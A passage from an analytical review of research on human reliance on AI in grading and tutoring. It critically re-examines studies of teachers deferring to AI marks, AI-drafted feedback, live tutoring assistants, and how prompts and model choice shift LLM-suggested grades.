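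Megalokonomou has publicly stressed the irony that the people most likely to adopt AI early seem the least likely to catch its errors. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* repeats the claim without a caveat. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. This matters because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups don't differ significantly from each other.

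The groups also differ less than their names suggest. "Younger" means under 51, the median age in the sample. On the scale for technological literacy, which ran from −5 to 5, the median was 4, so a fairly confident teacher who scored 3 counted as having low literacy. The gap also did not vary significantly with years of teaching experience, which is surprising if age matters, since younger teachers have usually taught for less time. By contrast, the more experienced of the pathologists described earlier relied less on the AI.

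Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers may have deferred more because AI advice has more influence where the criteria are ambiguous. This is plausible for essays, but the humanities exercise in the experiment had the same right-or-wrong list as the mathematics exercise, so the 5 was just as plainly wrong. If the difference is real, it probably reflects habits these teachers brought from more subjective marking. One respondent expected the opposite pattern, writing that AI was fair and accurate in science but not good at grading the humanities.

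### Whether harshness looks like competence

After entering their mark, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on five qualities: ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and comprehension (whether the reasoning behind the mark was clear). Each rating ran from −5 to 5. Goulas and colleagues used the ratings to argue that teachers left the harsh AI's mark largely alone because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people read strictness in an AI as competence.

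The statistical method behind this account, mediation analysis, splits the label's effect on the gap into an indirect part that runs through a rating and a direct part that doesn't. The indirect part is a product:

indirect effect = (change in the rating due to the AI label) × (change in the gap per point of the rating)

For harsh errors, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through responsibility. Goulas and colleagues divide each by the total effect of 0.300 and attribute 73 per cent of the effect to ability and 47 per cent to responsibility. The indirect effects through fairness, intent and comprehension were not significant.

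Those two shares alone add up to 120 per cent, so they can't be separate portions of one effect. In the published estimates for the harsh version, the indirect and direct effects add up to about 0.34 for each of the five ratings (0.218 + 0.124 for ability, 0.143 + 0.196 for responsibility), which is what fitting a separate model for each rating would produce. The ratings overlap heavily, with an internal consistency of 0.90 out of 1 across all five, so a teacher who rated the grader as able usually rated it well in other respects too. The analysis therefore counts much of the same effect under both ability and responsibility. The shares were also calculated by dividing by 0.300, but the models imply a total of about 0.34, which would reduce them to 64 and 42 per cent.

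The same problem arises in genetics. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* uses simulations to show that estimating mediators one at a time double-counts their effects when one mediator causes another. In *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, the shares added up to more than 100 per cent, so the researchers analysed several immune markers together. In one of their joint models, only one marker still had a significant effect of its own. Goulas and colleagues add and remove ratings in sequence in an appendix, but the 73 and 47 per cent figures come from the one-at-a-time estimates.

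A more basic problem is the sign of the ability effect. The indirect effect of +0.218 is a product of two factors, so both must be positive or both negative. Goulas and colleagues describe both as positive, saying that the AI label raised perceived ability and that higher perceived ability went with a larger gap. Yet they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both versions. If the label lowered the ability rating by, say, one point, the gap would have to shrink by 0.22 for each extra point of perceived ability. Teachers who thought better of the grader would then have corrected its harsh mark more, the reverse of the proposed explanation. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could in principle change the sign of the label's effect on the rating, but that would be surprising in a randomised experiment where the unadjusted ratings were far lower for the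 AI.

Goulas and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader by a smaller margin in the harsh version. The gap could be smaller because teachers thought more of a harsh AI or because they thought less of a harsh colleague. The paper's description of the ratings suggests the second explanation, since teachers judged the human grader differently depending on whether the mark was harsh or lenient but judged the AI about the same either way. Ability ratings averaged 0.67 in the harsh version and 1.03 in the lenient one, so harshness went with lower perceived ability overall.

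This suggests another explanation for the main result, which is that teachers may have discounted the harsh mark more when it came from a colleague. Perhaps a person who gives 5 for four right answers out of five seems careless or unkind, while an AI seems to be applying a rule. Teachers would then have kept the AI's mark more often without thinking the AI especially competent. The experiment can't confirm this either, because without a group that saw no suggested mark, it can't show which label changed the teachers' behaviour.

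A further problem for any explanation based on the ratings is that teachers gave them after marking, so the marks may have influenced them. A teacher who has just raised a 5 to an 8 may rate the first grader's ability low for consistency, while one who kept the 5 has a reason to rate it high. Goulas and colleagues put the ratings last so that they wouldn't influence the marks, which was sensible for measuring the main effect. But *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (Chaudoin, Gaines and Livny, 2021), which they cite on this point, shows that question order can change the conclusions of a mediation analysis even when the main effect stays similar, and recommends randomising the order in most cases. Goulas and colleagues call their mediation results suggestive.

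A better test would change what teachers know about the grader. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose randomly giving or withholding information about the suspected cause. Here, the experiment could show some teachers identical accuracy records for the AI and the colleague. If the extra deference to the AI disappeared in that group, beliefs about competence would be a much more likely explanation for it.

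### What teachers said about AI grading

At the end of the survey, teachers gave their general views on the same scale from −5 to 5. The average was 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would be willing to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether this would be ethical. Forty-eight per cent used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, so the teachers weren't hostile to it in general, but only 16 per cent actively encouraged colleagues to adopt it.

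In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said the most surprising finding was the difference between what teachers said and how they behaved. She said their distrust "didn't make them more vigilant."

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Teachers' willingness to let AI grade varied widely (standard deviation 3.18), so many were in favour, and the sceptical teachers and the deferential ones may have been different people. Among the written comments that expressed reservations, three in four concerned moral or ethical blind spots, such as an AI's inability to take account of illness or an abusive home, and one in four concerned technical limits. A teacher can have these moral objections and still trust an AI to count correct answers. The exercise involved only counting, so it gave teachers no occasion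 to act on their main objection.

Even so, a school couldn't safely assume that a sceptical staff would catch a harsh marking tool's mistakes.

### From a checklist to a pile of scripts

Goulas and colleagues made the correct mark easy to work out to isolate the effect of the label. The experiment therefore measures teachers' reluctance to overrule a mark more than their ability to find an error. In ordinary marking, the teacher must decide which parts are right, and the AI may be wrong about those as well as the total. If the AI had ticked only two or three parts of the good script and suggested a 5, the list and the mark would have looked consistent, and a teacher would have had to read the answers to notice the problem.

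The researchers infer that teachers who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones. That seems likely where subtle errors take more work to catch, but teachers' reluctance to overrule the AI could be either stronger or weaker when the error is subtle. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

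The experiment also had each teacher mark only one exercise, without finding out whether the grader was reliable. Teachers marking 30 scripts would soon stop trusting a tool that gave nearly all of them a 5. A tool that was usually right but occasionally three points too low would be more dangerous, because teachers would have good reason to stop checking it. The experiment included no correct suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI label also makes teachers more likely to keep correct marks. If it does, that benefit has to be weighed against the harm from harsh errors.

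The incentives were also weak, because the charity got its €0.50 however carefully the teacher marked, and no student's grade depended on the answer. In other experiments, paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override AI advice. Teachers might therefore correct more errors when the marks count, though they would also have more scripts to mark.

The sample is large and covers much of Greece, but it isn't representative of Greek schoolteachers. The teachers' average age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek schoolteachers in general, and 8 per cent had a doctorate, compared with about 2 per cent. The survey also excluded evening, vocational and special schools. If the subgroup results are right, the higher share of doctorates would make the effect look larger than it is nationally, and the higher average age would make it look smaller.

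Goulas and colleagues suggest that similar failures of oversight may occur when doctors review AI diagnoses, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. The pathologists discussed earlier gave an AI's predictions a good deal of weight, whereas Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and didn't perform better on average with them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information when it wasn't. A marker could make the same mistake with an essay by treating a matching AI grade as independent confirmation when the same fluent introduction influenced both grades.

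## Tutors and teaching assistants who work from AI suggestions

The Greek teachers always had a suggested mark, and it was always wrong. In the Carnegie Mellon University experiment described in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), most of the AI verdicts were right, and every participant also judged some items without AI.

The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. After studying guidelines on effective praise, they read messages that tutors had written to praise a student for solving a mathematics problem, and decided whether each one was effective. Effective praise is sincere and specific and credits the student's effort, so a bare "good job" does not qualify. Two senior tutors had already labelled the messages and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements, so the benchmark labels did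 not depend on the AI.

Each participant judged 20 messages with each of five interfaces. One showed only the message. The other four added a verdict from an early version of GPT-4, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. GPT-4 was right on about 88 per cent of the full set of messages, but the researchers chose the messages shown so that it was right on 16 of every 20. The table gives the tutors' figure first and the Prolific participants' figure second.

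| Interface | Accuracy (%) | Errors where the AI was wrong (%) | Errors where the AI was right (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 / 71.4 | 52 / 54 | 25 / 22 | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 70.3 / 74.2 | 66 / 76 | 21 / 13 | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 70.7 / 76.2 | 65 / 79 | 20 / 10 | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict and reasons | 72.6 / 74.8 | 75 / 80 | 16 / 12 | 10.3 / 11.9 |
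| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 72.9 / 76.8 | 72 / 84 | 16 / 8 | 11.9 / 12.1 |

The AI improved accuracy only slightly, by an average of two percentage points among the tutors and four among the others across the four AI interfaces. Showing only the AI's verdict took no extra time. Showing reasons or highlights increased the time per item from six or seven seconds to between 10 and 13, and neither made people significantly more accurate.

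### How much of the over-reliance came from the AI

Chen and colleagues count a case of over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong and the person gives the same wrong answer. By that definition, tutors who saw a bare verdict over-relied on 66 per cent of the AI's errors and the Prolific participants on 76 per cent. But without AI, the two groups still got 52 and 54 per cent of such items wrong. The wrong verdicts therefore account for only about 14 percentage points of the tutors' errors and 22 of the Prolific participants'. The rest reflects difficulty, since people also struggled with the messages that misled GPT-4.

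Under-reliance must also be adjusted for the errors tutors make without the AI. Tutors rejected 21 per cent of the AI's correct verdicts, but they got 25 per cent of those items wrong when working alone. Most of what looks like resistance to the AI is existing error that the AI failed to remove.

The weight on the suggestion, w, measures how far people move towards the AI's answer, so it doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no verdict. A rough equivalent is the share of would-be disagreements with the AI that disappear once people see its verdict. On items the AI got wrong, tutors were right 48 per cent of the time alone and 34 per cent of the time with the verdict, so about 30 per cent of their correct disagreements disappeared. On items the AI got right, their error rate fell from 25 to 21 per cent, so about 18 per cent of their mistaken disagreements disappeared. For the Prolific participants,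 the corresponding shares are 47 and 40 per cent.

These shares compare averages and assume that seeing a verdict rarely makes anyone move away from it. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts under each interface, so the shares are also too imprecise to show that wrong verdicts swayed people more than right ones. But neither group showed any sign of coming round to right verdicts more readily than to wrong ones, as human review is supposed to ensure.

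### Why experienced tutors gained less

The tutors deferred to the AI's verdicts less than the Prolific participants did, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. They therefore avoided some of the AI's errors but missed more of its corrections, and there were four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. In a set of 20 items, the bare verdict corrected about 0.7 errors per tutor and caused about 0.6 new ones, compared with 1.4 and 0.9 per Prolific participant.

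The tutors may not have gained less, since the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The evidence that they relied less on the AI is stronger. Under three of the four AI interfaces (all but the verdict with written reasons alone), the tutors rejected significantly more correct verdicts and followed significantly fewer wrong ones than the other group.

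Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts and attribute their resistance to scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. But the tutors were no better at this task than the Prolific participants, scoring 69.6 per cent alone against 71.4. The groups also differed in age as well as experience, with the tutors averaging 22 years old and the Prolific participants 39. Some tutors may have had their own view of what good praise is. Even the two senior tutors who labelled the messages didn't always agree (kappa was 0.76).

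The experiment therefore shows that being more cautious about AI suggestions, without being more skilled, leads to worse results. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues did worse for a similar reason. A tutor who could recognise the AI's mistakes would still do well to override it, but experience or a job title is weak evidence of that ability.

Both groups also did worse than the AI alone, which by design scored 80 per cent, because most of their overrides were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, overriding improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Under the bare verdict, a typical tutor rejected 3.3 of the 16 right verdicts and 1.4 of the four wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the tutor's overrides were correct. The share was about the same for the Prolific participants. People working alone were right on three-quarters of the items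 that the AI got right but only half of those it got wrong, so their own judgement was of little use in correcting its errors.

To keep participants from losing confidence in the AI, the researchers made its first five verdicts under each interface correct, so all four errors fell among the remaining 15 items. This order may have made participants more likely to accept the wrong verdicts.

People followed the AI more when it gave written reasons, whether it was right or wrong. Adding reasons to the verdict raised tutors' error rate from 66 to 75 per cent on items the AI got wrong and lowered it from 21 to 16 per cent on items the AI got right. Highlights had no significant effect on either error rate. The reasons seem to have persuaded people more than they helped them check the AI's verdicts, so explanations are a doubtful remedy for over-reliance.

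### Comments drafted from a rubric

Judging one line of praise takes a few seconds, far less time than commenting on an essay. Unlike a verdict, a suggested comment gives the marker text to send on.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested such a system, called FeedbackWriter, in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The students wrote two essays, revising each after receiving comments on a draft. The researchers randomly chose which assistants would use the AI for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without the AI had the same rubric and the same stock comments from earlier semesters.

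FeedbackWriter works through the rubric one item at a time, such as an item requiring students to recognise that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption. The AI, GPT-4o, first picks out the relevant sentences in the essay, which are highlighted on screen. It then writes a rationale and judges whether the essay satisfies the item. Finally, it drafts praise if the item is satisfied, or a question that hints at what is missing without stating it. For a student who had discussed only the oat milk market, it drafted a question about how almond milk relates to the alternatives when consumers choose between them.

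The assistant can move the highlight, reverse the verdict or ask for another draft. Reversing the verdict also switches the draft between praise and a question. The final comment box starts empty, so the assistant has to choose whether to insert the AI's draft, use a stock comment or write a new one. The verdict lacks this safeguard because it is already filled in.

Assistants reversed 11.3 per cent of the AI's verdicts and kept the rest. Of their 6,121 comments, 51.3 per cent came from AI drafts and another 22 per cent from the stock collection. They edited 806 of these inserted comments, fewer than one in five. Most edits made the comment more useful to the particular student. For example, when an essay mentioned "substitutes" without adding "in consumption", one assistant kept the AI's question and added another asking what kind of substitutes they were.

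The assistants accepted 89 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts, mostly because the verdicts were good, it seems, but probably also partly out of deference. In a separate check, one expert judged 60 of the essays on all 35 rubric items, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched the expert's 84.6 per cent of the time. By that standard, about 15 per cent of its verdicts were wrong, but the assistants reversed only 11 per cent. Even if every reversal had corrected an error, about four verdicts in 100 would have stayed wrong, or between one and two per essay. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single expert, and the assistants might have had good reason to disagree with that expert on some items.

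The share of verdicts that assistants flipped also fell, from about 13 per cent on the first essay to 2 per cent on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubric items, which is plausible, since they had reworked the rubrics with the instructors. But the groups had swapped, so different assistants checked the AI on the second essay. Those assistants may have had fewer errors to correct, or they may have missed more of them. Separate accuracy figures for the two essays would help show which happened.

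In interviews, the assistants said they judged each item themselves before looking at the AI's verdict. They found GPT-4o stricter than they were, and several preferred that. When the AI marks something as missing, an assistant can check by looking for it. But one assistant admitted that if the AI wrongly approved an item, "I might skip over something." Counting flipped verdicts can't detect these errors of omission.

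### Whether the revisions really improved

Students revised more successfully after AI-assisted feedback. Their average score rose from 47 to 69 per cent of the available points between draft and revision, compared with a rise from 50 to 67 per cent for students whose teaching assistants had no AI. Adjusted for the quality of the first draft and other factors, the difference was five percentage points. Lu and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 70th. That seems too high, because the revised essays' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points. A gain of five points is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which would move a student to roughly the 62nd percentile.

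The larger problem is that Lu and colleagues scored the essays with the same GPT-4o procedure that had produced the verdicts, because they found the assistants' own marks too inconsistent to use. GPT-4o could fail to recognise a student's wording and wrongly report that the essay doesn't explain a tax's effect on producers. If the assistant passed the comment on and the student rewrote the sentence in more standard terms, the score might go up even though the economics was already right. Lu and colleagues argue that the risk of bias is small because students wrote the essays, not the AI. This addresses a model's known preference for its own prose, but not a misreading that affects both the comment and the score.

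People graded a post-test without knowing which students had received AI-assisted feedback, which avoids the problem, and it showed no benefit. Average scores were 59 per cent with the AI and 56 per cent without, but the adjusted difference was slightly negative and not significant. The adjustment holds revision quality constant, so it would hide any learning that came from better revisions. By the study's estimates, though, a revision five points better goes with a post-test score less than half a point higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that one round of revision may be too little practice to affect test scores.

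Students whose assistants had the AI also received more feedback. Their first drafts got 10.5 comments on the first essay, compared with 6.6 for other students, and 15.1 on the second, compared with 7.5. The two groups therefore differed in how much feedback they received as well as in whether it was AI-assisted, and students are unlikely to fix a gap that nobody has pointed out. Assistants said in interviews that the AI saved them time, but the logs show that they spent about as long on each essay with it as without it.

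Another model, GPT-4.1, rated 97.6 per cent of the comments sent with AI assistance as accurate, and 96.0 per cent of those sent without it. Its ratings agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample. These figures cover the comments students received after the teaching assistants had checked the drafts. They don't show how many drafts were wrong to begin with, so we don't know what proportion the assistants caught.

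### Drafts offered after the mark

FeedbackWriter shows teaching assistants a verdict on an essay before they score it. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives a reason to keep marking separate from drafting feedback. In the study, a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI separately marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The two assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 87 per cent of the time. The AI matched the graduate mark 67 per cent of the time and the undergraduate mark 63 per cent of the time. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other on 93 per cent of answers but with the AI on only 33 per cent. The AI often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily, and it took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed.

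None of these assistants had seen the AI's verdicts, whereas those in the economics course saw them and accepted 89 per cent. The tasks and models differ too much to use the gap as a measure of deference to the AI.

The AI did better at writing comments. Thirteen other assistants ranked its comments against the human ones without knowing who wrote them. When both human markers had commented on an answer, the AI's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than either of theirs, though it also came last in 23. When neither had commented, often because the answer needed little comment, the assistants slightly preferred writing their own to using the AI's, which they found too long. Because the rankings were blind, deference to a machine can't explain the preference for the AI's comments, so some of the appeal of AI drafts must come from the text itself.

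*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a later field experiment in which eleven teaching assistants on a machine-learning course marked 88 students' homework over a semester. After marking an answer, the assistant clicked a button, and for a randomly chosen half of the answers an AI-drafted comment appeared. Assistants could use the comment, change it or ignore it, and they didn't have to give any feedback.

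The drafts made feedback more common. Assistants commented on 32.5 per cent of the answers with a draft and 21.7 per cent of those without one, a difference of 10.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). They didn't write faster per character. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because some assistants saved drafts they liked and may have reused them on answers without one.

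These assistants don't seem to defer to the drafts. When they commented on an answer that came with a draft, they used the draft 54 per cent of the time. Since they commented on only a third of those answers, they used fewer than one draft in five. Their final comments also differed considerably from the drafts, with an average overlap of 0.60, where 1 means identical wording. By the last homework, assistants used drafts in only 34 per cent of the comments where one was available, down from 60 per cent on the first.

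Graduate assistants used drafts in 82 per cent of such comments and undergraduates in 41 per cent, yet the graduates rated the drafts as less useful (2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3). The graduates also changed the wording less. The ratings cover every draft an assistant saw, while the usage figures cover only the answers they commented on. The graduates may therefore have passed on text they didn't think much of, perhaps to save effort, or they may have ignored most drafts as useless and sent the few good ones. Experience didn't make these assistants resist AI, although the Carnegie Mellon results might suggest that it would.

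For 3.9 per cent of the drafts, or about 55 answers, assistants reported that seeing the draft made them want to lower the mark they had just given. Several remembered going back and finding an error they had missed, so the draft can work as a second check on a mark given independently. Some of the second thoughts may also have been a response to a harsh comment. Nobody compared the original and reconsidered marks with a benchmark, so it is unknown how many second thoughts were corrections and how many were reactions to harsh comments.

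Mahinpei and colleagues didn't measure whether the drafts were correct either. Students rated the feedback about equally useful with and without drafts (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5), but a student who has misunderstood a topic would have trouble noticing that a comment about it is wrong.

### Suggestions during a live lesson

A tutor in a live chat has less time to check an AI suggestion than a teaching assistant grading essays. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI suggestions to live tutors, with 783 tutors and 1,013 American students aged roughly eight to 12. Tutors taught mathematics by text chat. Those in the treatment group had a button that sent the recent conversation to GPT-4 and returned three possible replies, each following a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. Tutors could edit a reply,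 ask for a new one or choose another strategy.

Students whose tutors had access to the tool passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for other students. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave generic encouragement less often. The trial found no effect on end-of-year test scores, but it lasted only about two months and most students had few sessions with a tutor who had the tool.

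The gain was largest among the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose students' pass rate rose from 56 to 65 per cent. This fits the idea that AI suggestions help most where a person's own skill is weakest, but the evidence is a little weak. In a model that also controlled for experience, the lowest-rated tutors gained 5.9 percentage points more than the highest-rated, with a standard error of 3.6. More experienced tutors were also slightly less likely to use the tool.

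Tutors pressed the button in only 29 per cent of the sessions where they could. Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points in the sessions where tutors used it, which is roughly the overall gain divided by that share. This assumes that access affected the pass rate only through use of the tool, but tutors with access had also received extra training. The researchers expected any effect of that training to be small.

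Tutors asked for suggestions when they wanted them, so the usage rate is little help in judging how much they deferred to the AI. In earlier work on the same method, teachers rated the AI's replies above those the tutors had originally sent, which is some evidence of the suggestions' quality. Tutors in the trial complained that some suggestions were "too smart" for the child's grade and needed simplifying. The pass rate combines the effects of good and bad suggestions, so it shows that access did more good than harm on average, but not how often tutors sent students something false.

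A more recent British trial reversed the arrangement, so that the AI wrote every message and the tutor decided whether to send it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, reports on 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned the session to a tutor working alone or to one supervising LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The researchers told tutors to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

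Tutors approved 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts without changing a character. Of the changes they made, 44 per cent adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood and wanted to move on, and 20 per cent adjusted the tone. The tutors who made these changes were reading the drafts and had information about their students that the model lacked. Tutors also came to like the drafts, and one said she was disappointed when a session came without them.

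The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all 3,617 drafts, but by their description they reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Any false statement that a tutor approved unchanged would be among the other 2,691, where deference to the AI would do harm. The 0.1 per cent rate is therefore accurate only if tutors approved no drafts containing errors. The true rate may well be low, since the system gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Measuring it would require checking a sample of the drafts approved unchanged.

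The students' results are somewhat reassuring. After a supervised LearnLM session, 93.0 per cent of students corrected their original mistake, compared with 91.2 per cent after a session with a tutor alone. The shares who answered the first question of the next topic correctly were 66.2 and 60.7 per cent respectively. The 95 per cent credible interval for that 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI's advantage is likely but not established. Frequent false statements would probably have produced worse results, but a handful could easily have had little effect on the averages.

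Eighty-two per cent of the tutors chose being able to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. But a tutor who supervises more conversations has less time to read each draft. Tutors switched between supervising and teaching within the same class periods, so the researchers could not rigorously measure the workload in each condition. The trial therefore can't show whether tutors approved drafts less carefully as the number of conversations grew.

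## How the instructions given to the model change the marks it suggests

A teacher who defers to an AI's mark also defers to whoever wrote the AI's instructions. In the weighted-average model, changing the suggestion by d marks changes the final mark by w × d. If a school tells its marking software to be stricter and the suggested marks fall by six, teachers with a w of 0.5 will give three marks fewer. Comparing the teachers' marks with one another won't reveal the change, because the teachers all use the same software.

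The largest recent test of such instructions comes from a Cambridge-led team, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments that academics at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 of them under 27 different prompts, which combined three versions each of three ingredients:

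- the rubric: none, short grade descriptions, or the university's full rubric
- the grade distribution: none, the share of essays in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle
- the marking method: straight to a mark, criterion by criterion, or degree class first

The researchers then used each model's most accurate prompt on the remaining 608 assignments.

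Gemini's typical error (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100 depending on the prompt. Claude's ranged from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's only from 8.8 to 9.5. Each model did best with a different prompt. The best prompts also differed between universities, but this part of the study had only 27 complete Cambridge assignments and 32 from Nottingham, so chance could explain much of that difference.

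### Rubrics and official answers

Compared with no rubric, the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the other two models.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Lin had two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then mark all the answers, including their own. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 questions that had detailed marking criteria. Without the criteria but with the official answer, marks rose by 1.6 per cent of full marks and the models agreed with one another as well as before. Without the official answer, marks rose by 7.4 per cent of full marks. Agreement, measured as the share of variation in marks that comes from the answers and not the markers, fell from 0.89 to 0.63. The spread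 of marks also narrowed, to 68 per cent of the original for the typical question.

The two results are compatible because an official answer contains facts to check, while an essay rubric mostly contains phrases like "excellent range and command of material". But Lin's study had no human marks, so it mainly shows that official answers make models agree. An official answer can also lead to marking errors. In the proof-marking study described earlier, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the AI the instructor's solution, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach.

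A checklist might give a model more to check than a general description of quality. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) tested this in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, where four instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten answers to a physics exam question. They marked ten answers with a broad rubric, which gave a mark for each broad skill, and the other ten with a checklist, which gave points for specific steps. For middling answers, agreement among all five markers was 0.30 with the broad rubric and between 0.77 and 0.90 with the checklist.

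This is weak evidence that the checklist improved the AI's marking. The two rubrics were used on different answers, and only three of the first ten were middling. Agreement among the instructors alone rose just as sharply, from 0.28 to 0.89. The statistic also describes the average of all five markers' scores, four of them instructors, so it can be high even if GPT-4o's marks contain a good deal of error.

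### Examples, grade distributions and warnings

Tang and colleagues also added one full-credit answer, with the instructors' marks, to the checklist prompt as an example. This lowered GPT-4o's average mark by 0.7 to 2.3 points out of 20, depending on the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Individual marks moved much further, and in both directions. One student, to whom the instructors gave an average of 18, got about 20 from GPT-4o without the example and between 9 and 12.5 with it. Another, to whom the instructors gave 6.75, got between 6.5 and 10 without the example and between 12.5 and 16 with it.

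The example also made the second student's mark far less repeatable. Over four runs, its standard deviation rose from 1.3–3.3 points to 5.9–7.1. Temperature had no consistent effect on agreement. With one example and ten answers, the experiment is too small to show that examples generally do harm. The example was a perfect answer, which gives no guidance on partial credit, so an example of middling work might have helped more.

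Telling the models what share of essays usually falls into each degree class worked a little better, reducing the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini in the Cambridge-led study. GPT became no more accurate, and its marks, which were already too low, fell by a further 0.9.

The models were warned that AI markers tend to compress marks into the middle of the scale, and were asked to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. The warning made no model more accurate. Claude's average error rose by 0.21 marks, and both Claude and GPT marked slightly lower overall. Human markers didn't improve much either when Hughes and colleagues warned them about the contrast effect.

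### Strict and liberal marking

In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six AI models mark 28 students' discrete mathematics exams under two policies. The strict baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave partial credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation, but barred the models from assuming reasoning the student hadn't shown.

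All six models came closer to the human marks under the liberal policy. The average error in a student's total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 16.3 to 11.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. The average error can't fall by more than the average change in the totals, so the policy must have changed these models' totals by an average of about five points or more per student. The human totals spanned only about 30 points, so this is a large effect for a change in wording.

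Liberal prompts may not be more accurate in general, because Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy to suit these markers after preliminary marking had turned out too harsh. More accurate marks also don't guarantee a better ranking of students. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, that drop could be chance, and the correlation rose or barely changed for at least four of the other models.

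Models given the same instructions also differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing a model by correlation would hardly see the difference in severity. Rewording the rubric left the models' order of severity mostly unchanged in Portuguese but changed it considerably in a similar test on English essays.

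Upgrading the model can change the marks it suggests, just as a new instruction can. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, equivalent to 13 marks out of 100. After such an upgrade, teachers with a w of 0.5 would lower their marks by six to seven out of 100, even if the prompt stayed the same.

Schools can correct some of this by comparing the AI's marks with human marks on a sample of essays and adding the average difference to the AI's marks. This reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 167 with a sample of ten essays, and to 160 with 100. The remaining error is mostly disagreement over particular essays, which adding the same number to every mark can't fix for either AI or human markers.

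### Comments before or after the mark

A prompt can ask the model to comment before giving a mark, or to give the mark and then explain it. The evidence conflicts on which order produces more accurate marks. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) reports that writing the feedback first improved essay scoring. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that giving the score first was more accurate, but its model had been specially trained to score essays, which may explain the difference.

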